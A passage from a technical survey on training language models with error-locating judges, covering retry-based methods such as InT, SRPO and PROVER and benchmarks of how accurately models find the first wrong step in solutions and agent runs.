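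A judge can also supply token weights as text. Huang and colleagues asked the Instruct model to divide each response into short parts and rate their importance from 1 to 5. It often failed to reproduce the response accurately, so only 10,111 of about 60,000 pairs were usable. The team trained on these for five rounds instead of one. The policy reached 58.0% on AlpacaEval and 61.4% on Arena-Hard, compared with 60.8% and 52.1% with attention-based weights. Stated ratings were therefore competitive without access to the model's internals, so a closed model could provide them. However, because the model was asked to rate only importance, a false statement central to a chosen response could still receive a 5.

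## Testing a located error by retrying from that point

CAPO and VPPO train directly on a judge's verdict about where a solution went wrong. Several methods from 2026 test that verdict by having the policy retry from just before the supposed error. They then use the new outcomes to decide what to reinforce.

Let $V(s)$ be the probability that the policy reaches a right answer from the partial solution $s$. A step that takes the solution from $s$ to $s'$ changes its prospects by $V(s')-V(s)$, and new attempts from both points give an estimate of that change. If five of eight attempts succeed from just before step 9 and only one of eight from just after it, step 9 probably did the damage. Testing every step like this is expensive, since a 50-step solution would need about 400 attempts. A judge makes the test affordable by choosing one place to check. (The method in *GPO* instead picks the step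 with the highest estimated advantage and trains on new attempts from there.)

Some methods retry only from the earlier point, which is a weaker test. If every retry fails, the judge may have picked the wrong step, or the problem may be too hard for the policy.

### Self-location of errors

Using the policy itself as the judge avoids running a second model. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested whether eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, could find their own first mistake. The models wrote one short step at a time, each a single observation, calculation or deduction. When the answer was wrong, the same model was given its numbered steps, was told that the answer was wrong, and named the step where the reasoning first failed. It then kept the steps before that one and continued from there.

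In one example, Qwen2.5-32B tried to find the distance between two parallel lines. In step 3 it planned to project a connecting vector onto some vector perpendicular to the lines, which is wrong because many such vectors exist and each gives a different answer. In step 4 it picked one and got about 3.65. The model first located the error in step 4, so its retry used the same faulty plan with another vector and gave 6.40. In the next round it located the error in step 3, used a different method and got the right answer, 7.

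Samanta and colleagues set a reference step for each solution by having three Claude models locate the first error. They used the step that at least two of the models named, or the median if all three differed. All three agreed in 68% of cases. A retry starts from a clean prefix if the policy names the reference step or an earlier one, which happened 36% to 90% of the time, depending on the policy. When the policies instead saw the same solutions as continuous text and had to quote the faulty words, the range was 17% to 67%.

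A model could score 100% on this measure by always naming step 1, but the larger models' choices clustered around the reference step. Smaller models more often named a step that came after it. Retries from clean prefixes succeeded 2.7 times as often as retries that kept the error. Some of that difference may come from the problems themselves, because a mistake that is easy to find may also be easy to fix.

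### InT: replacing the first wrong step

Retrying can't help if the policy never finds a better step. On the hard mathematics problems in Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, more than 80% of groups contained no successful attempt at the start of training, so GRPO learned nothing from them. The mistakes were also far from the beginning. When Gemini 2.5 Pro located the first errors, more than 60% came after step 50. (Elsewhere in the paper the figure is over 70%.)

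Intervention training gives the policy its own failed solution and a reference solution. The policy checks its steps against the reference and looks for the first critical error, meaning a factual or logical mistake that the solution never recovers from. It then writes one replacement step, which must not reveal the final answer. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters.

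Yang and colleagues tested these corrections on 334 problems that the policy had failed in all of 128 attempts. They let it continue from different starting points, with 32 attempts each:

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 40 | 0.10% |
| Steps before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| The same steps and the original error | 29 | 0.07% |
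| The same steps and the policy's correction | 80 | 1.56% |
| The same, correction written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| The same, correction by a 30B model with the reference solution | 101 | 2.87% |

The two columns are inconsistent. Solving 29 problems takes at least 29 successful attempts, which would be 0.27% of 334 × 32 attempts, not 0.07%. The percentages may cover several failed solutions per problem. Both columns still show that going back to just before the error achieved almost nothing by itself, and that the improvement came from the new step.

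That step contains information from the reference solution, and the prompt includes an instruction to the policy to make sure no key insight is missing. The gain therefore reflects the value of the hint as well as how accurately the error was located. Inserting the same hint at a random earlier step would help separate the two effects.

The retries also act as a filter. The researchers kept a correction only if at least one of 32 continuations reached the right answer, which left 1,076 problems out of 4,048. They then fine-tuned the policy by ordinary imitation on the correct steps $s_{<k}$ and the replacement $\tilde s_k$:

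$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{i<k}\log\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})-\log\pi_\theta(\tilde s_k\mid x,s_{<k}).$$

Unlike Step-DPO, this loss has no term for the wrong step, which becomes less likely only because the replacement becomes more likely. The fine-tuned policy solved 202 of 235 problems at least once, compared with 196 without the filter. It solved 162 when training left out the steps before the correction, probably because it then often began differently and never reached the point where the correction applied. It solved only 111 when training also included the rest of the successful solution, which Yang and colleagues attribute to less varied attempts.

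After fine-tuning, the policy was trained for 400 steps with GRPO. The table shows accuracy on two tests and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts on the other two.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench, 8 attempts | Apex Shortlist, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 41.6% | 26.2% | 20.8% |
| GRPO | 23.5% | 46.5% | 35.2% | 22.7% |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% |
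| Fine-tuning on the policy's full rewrites, then GRPO | 15.5% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.6% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 28.2% |

The paper emphasises a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, but training with GRPO alone gained almost 12. The remaining 2.2 points are equivalent to less than one of the 40 test problems. Across all four tests, InT's average lead over GRPO was 3.0 points. The lead is 5.5 points in the paper's averages because they also include the reward on the training problems, where InT scored 28.8 and GRPO scored 13.5.

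Fine-tuning on reference solutions did worse than no training. Those solutions contain text the policy would rarely write, whereas an InT example is mostly the policy's own work plus a correction, usually under 200 tokens. This is consistent with the Step-DPO and Mask-DPO results on unfamiliar text, and the familiarity of the text may explain as much of InT's success as locating the error does. The 30B model's corrections were clearly better in the retry test, but no policy was trained on them.

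### SRPO: learning from the retries

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, brought self-location into reinforcement learning. Their method, self-reset policy optimisation (SRPO), needs no reference solution, only a way to check the final answer. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes solutions step by step until one fails. SRPO sets the failed solution aside and collects a group of four others, as in GRPO.
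2. The policy reads the failed solution and names the first wrong step, $h$.
3. SRPO keeps the steps before $h$, and the policy writes four new continuations from there.
4. SRPO computes GRPO's advantages separately in each group, with the division by the standard deviation.
5. One update uses both groups, but leaves out the tokens of the kept steps.

For the group of $G$ continuations, the loss is

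$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,s_{<h},y_{i,<t}),$$

where $T_i$ is the number of new tokens in continuation $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. If one of four continuations succeeds, its tokens get an advantage of $+1.73$ and those of the other three get $-0.58$. All four share the same opening, so the difference in outcome must come from what followed. The mask also concentrates the update. In a solution of 2,000 tokens that keeps the first 1,200, the new tokens have a weight of $1/800$ each instead of $1/2000$.

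SRPO still assigns credit uniformly within each continuation, whereas Step-DPO trains only on the first new step. SRPO also gets no training signal from a group in which all four continuations have the same outcome. In a run on programming problems, this happened in 65% to 88% of the retry groups, compared with 31% to 66% of the ordinary ones. Only 3.9% of continuations succeeded at first, and 12.5% did by the end.

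Liu and colleagues suggest a related extension of VPPO, which would store correct openings and train the policy to complete them.

### The theorem on improvable states

Samanta and colleagues support SRPO with a theorem about an idealised version. They call a state improvable if some available action beats the policy's average by at least a threshold $\tau$. Let $p$ be the fraction of the policy's visited states that are improvable. The theorem compares resetting to random visited states with resetting only to improvable ones, which an oracle (a test that is never wrong) identifies.

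| | Random resets | Improvable states only |
|---|---|---|
| Samples needed, in proportion to | $1/(\tau^2p^2)$ | $1/\tau^2$ |
| Guaranteed rise in expected reward | $\tau^2p^2/(8HR)$ | $\tau^2p/(16HR)$ |

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $R$ is the largest reward for one step. If a tenth of the states are improvable, the oracle cuts the samples needed by a factor of 100 and makes the guaranteed gain five times as large. Nine in ten random resets land where there is little to gain, so the average benefit is a tenth as large while the noise stays the same. Measuring an effect a tenth the size takes 100 times as many samples. The comparison assumes that the other states offer almost no improvement.

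The proof also requires that rewards have an upper limit and that one of a finite set of candidate functions gives the true value of every action. It covers a single update of conservative policy iteration, an algorithm that mixes a small amount of an improved policy into the old one. The number of samples needed grows with the number of possible actions, which is extremely large when an action is a sentence. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect targeted resets to help, but no usable estimate of how much.

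Another gap between the theorem and SRPO is that the idealised algorithm tries all actions equally often, while SRPO tries only what the policy is likely to write. This matters for InT's hard problems, where a much better step existed at the point of error, so the state was improvable, but the policy almost never found that step by retrying.

### Results across seeds

Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 Olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. They compared SRPO with GRPO and with RRPO, which resets to a random step. SRPO and RRPO both retry from a shared opening and differ only in where the retry starts, so comparing them provides the control that Step-DPO lacks. Each figure below averages three training runs with different random seeds and is followed by the standard deviation.

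| Policy and test | Before | GRPO | Random resets | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, Olympiad mathematics | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 71.4 | 69.5 ± 2.8 | 69.6 ± 3.9 | 74.9 ± 0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| Materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 ± 5.7 | 37.5 ± 2.9 | 39.3 ± 2.6 |
| Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |
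| OLMo-3-7B, StrategyQA | 55.0 | 62.0 ± 4.6 | 68.1 ± 0.1 | 66.6 ± 2.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 72.3 ± 0.6 | 56.9 ± 25.7 | 74.8 ± 1.0 |
| Materials science | 44.6 | 51.3 ± 2.6 | 37.9 ± 18.9 | 55.9 ± 0.6 |
| Physics | 45.4 | 42.3 ± 5.4 | 33.9 ± 12.1 | 54.5 ± 2.0 |

SRPO had the best score on seven of the ten tests with Qwen and six with OLMo, but scores varied widely between seeds. For Qwen on physics, SRPO led random resets by 5.7 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 10 points. OLMo's CommonsenseQA result with random resets is consistent with two runs near 72% and one near 27%, so some of SRPO's lead over random resets may come from a single failed run. SRPO's results for OLMo varied much less, which could mean that choosing the reset point makes training more stable, but three runs are too few to tell.

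With Qwen, random resets produced roughly 70% to 80% of SRPO's gain over GRPO on CommonsenseQA, materials science and physics, so most of the benefit on those tests came from retrying and the rest from choosing where to retry. On StrategyQA, random resets did no better than GRPO.

It is also odd that the large gains were in subjects absent from the training data, while none of the methods improved Qwen on Olympiad mathematics. Training on 400 mathematics problems seems unlikely to have made the policy better at physics. The policy may instead have become better at giving its answers in a usable form.

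On medium-difficulty programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than either alternative. Training and evaluation used the same 383 problems with different test cases, so the result measures learning speed more than ability on new problems. SRPO's training took about 1.5 times as long as GRPO's, because the retries can't begin until the policy has located an error.

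### The audit against Claude Opus 4.5

To find out how well the policy chose its resets, Samanta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 locate the first error in failed programming solutions written by OLMo-3-7B after SRPO training. The solutions averaged about 17 steps. About half of the policy's resets came at or before the step that Opus identified. At least one of the four new attempts was correct in 28.7% of those cases, compared with 16.3% when the reset came later and so kept the error. The success rate kept falling as the resets moved further past the error.

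Opus's verdicts are therefore useful for judging where a retry will work. If half the resets are early enough, about 22.5% of all retry groups contain a correct attempt. If every group did as well as the early ones, that share would rise to 28.7%. More groups would then give a training signal, which matters because most give none.

But this estimate assumes that moving the reset would make the late cases as easy to fix as the early ones. The policy may have located errors correctly mainly on problems it was close to solving anyway. An early reset also gives the policy more of the solution to redo, so it may help for reasons other than accuracy. To remove these differences, one could reset each failed solution twice, once at the policy's step and once at Opus's.

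Even that would measure only whether the retries succeed. The paper attributes the gap between SRPO and ideal resets to the accuracy of self-location, but no policy was trained with Opus choosing the resets, so the size of that gap is unknown. Opus's choice may also be wrong. A correct attempt after a late reset could mean that the policy corrected its earlier mistake, or that the step Opus marked as an error was sound.

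*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a stronger model during training to propose better actions, but not to choose where to retry. The stronger model suggests alternatives at each step of a failed run, and a process reward model picks the steps where the policy's action scores low and an alternative scores high. The policy then continues from each alternative. If it succeeds, the alternative becomes the chosen action in a DPO pair and the policy's original action becomes the rejected one. This filters out alternatives that the reward model overrated, unless the policy can still complete the task from them.

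### PROVER: letting outcomes set the credit

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROVER, a method that tests both sides of the chosen passage. Its judge looks for what went right in a successful run rather than for an error.

PROVER applies to groups in which one to three of eight attempts succeed. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini by default, reads the shortest successful run and can search the failed ones. It looks for a mistake that several failed runs share, then picks the shortest passage of the successful run, at most four turns, that avoids or solves it. PROVER restores the environment to its state just before the passage and samples eight continuations, then does the same from just after it. If $\hat V_{\text{before}}$ and $\hat V_{\text{after}}$ are the shares that succeed, each token in the passage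 gets the advantage

$$A=A_{\text{GRPO}}+\max(\hat V_{\text{after}}-\hat V_{\text{before}},\,0).$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeeded, so the successful run has a GRPO advantage of 0.75. If two of eight continuations succeed when started before the passage and five of eight succeed when started after it, the bonus is the difference, 0.375. Tokens in the passage then get an advantage of 1.125, and the rest of the run keeps 0.75. The judge only chooses the passage, and a poor choice should result in little or no bonus.

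However, eight continuations give a noisy estimate. If a passage makes no difference and the policy succeeds half the time whether it continues from before or after the passage, the estimate is still positive about 40% of the time. The average bonus for such a passage is about 0.10, because PROVER keeps positive estimates and discards negative ones. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

They trained policies on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, where an agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5-4B. CriticSearch has GPT-5.4-mini label the actions good or bad and uses the labels directly to compute the advantages.

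| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as PROVER | 93.3% | 44.9% | 41.2% | 59.8% |
| CriticSearch | 95.3% | 48.1% | 43.5% | 62.3% |
| PROVER, random passage | 94.0% | 42.4% | 42.8% | 59.7% |
| PROVER, Qwen3.5-9B as judge | 98.5% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 62.8% |
| PROVER, GPT-5.4-nano | 94.8% | 46.2% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
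| PROVER, GPT-5.4-mini | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% | 64.4% |
| PROVER, GPT-5.4 | 96.3% | 47.2% | 43.8% | 62.4% |

Choosing passages at random brought no gain over GRPO, so the judge's choice mattered more here than it did for SRPO with Qwen. On SearchQA, only 19.5% of random passages had a positive estimate, compared with 58% to 72% of the passages judges chose. Extra attempts without a judge didn't help either.

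PROVER also beat CriticSearch with the same underlying judge, by 2.1 points here and by 5.2 for a 2B policy. This is the closest comparison between testing a judge's verdict and trusting it. But CriticSearch labels actions in all eight runs, good and bad, while PROVER adds credit to one passage in one run. Comparing PROVER with a version that gives the judge's passage a fixed bonus, without retries, would measure the test's contribution more directly.

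The strongest judge, GPT-5.4, did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in all three environments. Jung and colleagues conclude that PROVER doesn't need a frontier model, since the numbers come from the outcomes. That is plausible, but the differences between judges are small. GPT-5.4-mini led by about 13 of 400 questions on SearchQA, 3 of 134 games on ALFWorld and 4 of 500 purchases on WebShop. The paper's standard deviations come from repeated evaluations, so they don't include the variation between training runs, which was large for SRPO.

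The judge cost only about $4 to $11 for 100 training updates of the 4B policy, and the retries increased the amount of text the policy generated by 2% to 17%. Restoring the environment exactly for a retry can be harder. It is easy in a simulated shop but often impossible once an agent has sent an email or placed a real order.

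## How accurately models locate errors

PROVER's retries limit the damage when the judge chooses badly, but most of the other methods act directly on the judge's verdict, so how well they work depends on whether the judge can find the error. Researchers usually measure this ability by comparing the judge's verdicts with human annotations.

### Measures of error location

A judge can correctly decide that a solution is wrong but blame the wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Qwen2-7B tries to find the whole number $n$ from 0 to 180 for which the cosine of $n$ degrees equals the cosine of 568 degrees. The correct answer is 152.

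| Step | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cosine repeats every 360° | Correct |
| 2 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so use cos 208° | Correct |
| 3 | Claim that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | First error |
| 4 | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28° | Follows correctly from step 3 |

A judge given the correct answer can reject this solution because it leads to 28. If the judge identifies step 4 as the mistake, where the 28 first appears without its minus sign, it has detected the error without locating it.

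First-error accuracy is the share of faulty solutions in which the judge names exactly the first wrong step. A judge that finds fault with everything could still do well on this measure, so benchmarks also include correct solutions, where any flagged step is a false alarm. If $a$ is first-error accuracy and $b$ is the share of correct solutions that the judge passes, the usual summary is their harmonic mean,

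$$F=\frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

which is low if either share is low. Suppose a judge rejects 90 of 100 faulty solutions but names the right step in only 60, and passes 80 of 100 correct ones. It scores 84.7 for detecting errors and 68.6 for locating them.

Ordinary text has no numbered steps and may contain several errors, so researchers compare the passages, or spans, marked by the judge and an annotator. Precision is the share of the judge's spans that match the annotator's, recall is the share of the annotator's spans that the judge found, and F1 is their harmonic mean. These scores depend on what counts as a match. If the annotator marks "40 days" and the judge marks only "40", a rule that measures overlap as a share of the shorter span counts a full match. Character F1 compares the marked characters. The judge marked 2 of the annotator's 7 characters and no others, so its precision is 100%,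 its recall is 29% and its character F1 is 0.44.

### Mathematics

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two of which are mostly Olympiad-level. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divided them into steps of similar size. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then marked the first wrong step, using reference solutions. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed, which excluded about 30%. A judge's overall score is the average of its harmonic means on the four sources.

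The annotators often disagreed about where a solution first went wrong. Even among the faulty solutions kept after filtering, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 67% of those from GSM8K and 48% of those from Omni-MATH. For correct solutions, the figures were 96% and 80%.

Annotators also found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that had a right answer, 18.8% of those from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. These results undermine the assumption behind Step-DPO and Step-Controlled DPO that a solution with a right answer contains only right steps.

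In the first results, from 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5, and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 87.9. CAPO's two judges, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 61.2 and 29.1, but they did not have the reference solutions that CAPO gives them.

More recently, *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 ProcessBench solutions from GSM8K and MATH. The model identified the exact first error in 85 of 100 faulty solutions, came within one step in 94, and judged 97 of 100 correct solutions to be correct, for a score of about 91. Two years earlier, o1-mini scored 93.2 on GSM8K and 88.9 on MATH without the reference solutions that Opus 5.5 received. A far more capable model would probably score higher if there were room to improve, so some of the remaining errors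 may be disagreements over which step was the first wrong one. With only 100 faulty solutions, the 85% also has a margin of error of about 7 points. The audit of SRPO's resets treated Claude Opus 4.5's choice as the true first error, so it may well have misplaced errors at least as often as Opus 5.5 did here.

Models locate errors less accurately on harder problems, and the gap between detecting an error and locating it is wider. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps. GPT-5 scored 89.5 for deciding whether a solution contained an error, but 69.7 for finding the first one. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the process reward model that reached 78.3 on ProcessBench, scored only 37.3 for finding the first error.

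*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with experts on 888 model-written proofs in undergraduate and doctoral mathematics, using two measures. The looser measure requires only that the judge's verdict on the proof agree with the experts'. The stricter one also requires the judge's location of the error and its reasons to agree with the experts', as assessed by another model.

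| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with the right location and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 explained the error wrongly or inadequately in about a quarter of its correct rejections. It was also too strict. Of the 95 valid proofs it rejected in one analysis, it rejected 94 for trivial reasons, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation. Judges probably do better on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a smaller judge gave conflicting verdicts across repeated runs. Stronger models have also appeared since these results were published in July 2026.

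### Agent runs

An agent's final reply may show no sign of an earlier mistake. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk to measure what a judge misses in such cases. A script produced correct six-step runs, and a program made faulty runs from them by adding one fault to each, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. The position and type of every fault are therefore known. The test set had 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six fault types, four of which left the reply to the customer unchanged.

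When Qwen2.5-14B saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these four faults, depending on the type. It can't have detected the faults, because the request and reply were exactly the same in the clean version of each run. It also flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the judge's flag rate on the clean originals from its flag rate on the faulty versions. The difference was zero for these four faults.

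When the same model saw the whole run and was told to check every step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it caught 69% of the same faults, so the instruction mattered as well as the extra information.

The step-checking judge was much worse at checking the reply itself. In 50 runs, the program added one of four invented promises to an otherwise correct reply. The judge caught one of the promises all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. In one of those 42 runs, the reply included a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere else in the run, and the judge went through all six steps and reported no errors.

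A smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, failed in the opposite way from the judge in the cosine example. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, but identified the exact faulty step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. It was therefore useless for detecting whether a run contained a fault, but fairly good at locating a fault that was there. Such a judge might still be useful in training that uses it only on failed attempts, where the outcome has already shown that something went wrong.

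The 14B judge scored perfectly largely because the test was simple. The runs were short and scripted, each contained a single fault, and the judge had a written procedure to compare them with. In 75 of the 200 runs, the reply also stated a different amount from the one refunded, which gave the judge a second clue. Mohammadi then had Qwen2.5-14B run the desk itself for 60 episodes. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of them. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13, along with 4 of the other 47.

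*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026) used more realistic runs from two agent benchmarks, one on customer support and one on data analysis. Open models judged each step, and three experienced data scientists reviewed the steps that the judges had flagged. About 88% of the best judge's flags marked a real error, and about 65% also had a sound explanation. Both figures measure precision. The number of errors that the judges missed is unknown because the reviewers checked only flagged steps.

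Reviewers may also be more likely to accept a verdict if they see it before forming their own. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *MQM Re-Annotation* by planting false error marks among real ones and asking professional translators to correct the annotations. The translators left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English texts and 25% in English–German texts, although a few careless reviewers accounted for much of this.

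### Translation

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, compared automatic judges with professional translators on 225 test questions that DeepL had translated from English, 25 in each of nine languages. One professional per language marked the errors. Two error spans counted as a match if they overlapped by at least 80% of the shorter one's length. All the judges are general language models except xCOMET-XXL, which specialises in assessing translations.

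| Judge | Span recall | Span F1 | Character F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

GPT-5.2 missed more than half of the errors that the professionals marked. Its precision, calculated from its recall and F1, was roughly 70%, so most of its marks matched a professional's. Its span F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages, which may reflect differences between annotators as much as between languages.

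Professionals also disagree a lot with one another. In Riley and colleagues' study of news translations, the character F1 between two professionals was 0.31 to 0.32 for Chinese–English and 0.32 to 0.35 for English–German. Agreement rose to between 0.36 and 0.39 after the same person or another reviewed each set of annotations. Translators who reviewed their own annotations marked 30% to 41% more errors, so much of the disagreement probably comes from errors that people miss on a first reading.

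GPT-5.2's character F1 of 0.48 is higher than these figures, but that doesn't show that it agrees with professionals better than they agree with each other, because the texts, most of the languages and the scoring were different. Riley and colleagues gave only half credit when two annotators marked the same characters but disagreed about severity, whereas Thellmann and colleagues calculated their figure without considering severity. A fair comparison would need a second professional annotator for each of the nine languages.

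### What changes a judge's accuracy

More capable judges are generally more accurate, and the weakest ones fail mainly by accepting almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B, which located the errors in Lin and colleagues' rerun of Step-DPO, scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on Hard2Verify. Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 models wrote and checked proofs, using 31 doctoral-level problems. Better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but proving ability correlated only weakly with overall judging scores (0.21), partly because GPT-5.5, the best prover, was very strict with valid proofs.

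It is less clear whether a judge needs to be as capable as the policy. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On most problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, and they conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. But a judge that approved every step would match the share of correctly written steps, so this is an easy standard to meet.

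Specialised training can make up for a smaller model. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter judge on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. On 94 held-out proofs, it accepted 81% of the valid ones and rejected 77% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 63% and rejected 80%. These figures don't measure how well the judge locates errors, and it may have seen other proofs of the same problems in training. The source of the training labels also matters. On ProcessBench, a 7B process reward model trained on human step labels scored 56.5, while Math-Shepherd, which learned from how often continuations reached the right answer, scored 31.5. Full-Step-DPO's reward model also learned from final answers.

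Giving a judge more time to reason helps more than sampling it repeatedly. On Hard2Verify, raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for grading individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote of up to 16 quick verdicts was no better than a single verdict. Mohammadi also found no gain from a majority vote of three, because the samples usually missed the same faults. Kong and colleagues had more success rejecting a proof if any of eight checks found an error, a rule close to CAPO's union voting. This raised the share of invalid proofs their judge rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted by only two percentage points.

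The best way to ask for the first error depends on the judge. Pandit and colleagues compared asking a judge for the first wrong step with asking it for a verdict on every step and taking the first negative one. Judging every step raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but it lowered the score of Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker open model, from 45.2 to 33.6.

When the policy judges its own work, it may also matter whether it is asked during the attempt or afterwards. Theron asked four models of 7 to 15 billion parameters to state their confidence after each step as they solved a problem. Their average confidence at the first wrong step was between 95% and 99.9%, and it hardly distinguished wrong steps from right ones. SRPO has some success with self-location, where the policy is asked to find its error only after the attempt has failed.

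A reference answer should help a model locate errors, but its effect is hard to isolate. Zheng and colleagues gave ProcessBench's annotators reference solutions because the annotators became hesitant when they were unsure how to solve a problem. CAPO's experiment without reference solutions measured only how well the policy performed.

Longer responses give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm before it reaches the real error. Theron calculates that a judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps has a 23% chance of flagging at least one of the first five. The correct solutions in ProcessBench's two easier sources average five to six steps, so Opus 5.5's three false alarms in 100 suggest a rate of about 0.5% per step. Even at that rate, the judge would wrongly flag something in about a quarter of correct 50-step passages, assuming the rate held for harder work and false alarms were independent.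 On InT's hard problems, most of the first errors came after step 50.

Accuracy also depends on whether people in the field agree on what an error is. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people annotate 3,595 solutions in science and logic, with two rounds of discussion. All three annotators agreed on 92% of the solutions in inductive reasoning and 87% in physics, but only 76% in biology and 72% in mixed logical reasoning. Judges located errors much less accurately in these subjects than in mathematics. General language models tended to flag too many steps, and process reward models too few.

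Even in mathematics, researchers use different rules for what counts as an error. Pandit and colleagues count every step that builds on a mistake as wrong, while under Theron's and CAPO's instructions such a step is right if it follows correctly. Step 4 of the cosine solution is an error only under the first rule. Kong and colleagues asked their experts to separate fatal errors from slips that are easy to repair, because the first mistake in a proof may be a matter of notation while the argument fails much later. In such a proof, a judge that names the fatal error would be wrong by ProcessBench's standard, though it may have found the more useful place to correct the policy.

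## How a judge's mistakes affect the trained model

Even a fairly accurate judge can give a large share of its penalties to correct steps, because most steps are correct. Suppose a ten-step solution has one wrong step, and the judge penalises the wrong step 80% of the time (its recall) and each correct step 5% of the time (its false-alarm rate). On average it gives 0.8 penalties to the wrong step and $9\times0.05=0.45$ to correct ones, so 36% of its penalties fall on correct steps. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the share is 53%.

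For a solution of $n$ steps with one error, recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share is

$$\frac{(n-1)f}{(n-1)f+r}.$$

It grows quickly with length:

| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 23% |
| 5% | 36% | 75% |
| 10% | 53% | 86% |

The top row uses roughly the rate implied by Claude Opus 5.5's results on easy mathematics. Few judges in the methods covered so far are likely to have made mistakes that rarely.

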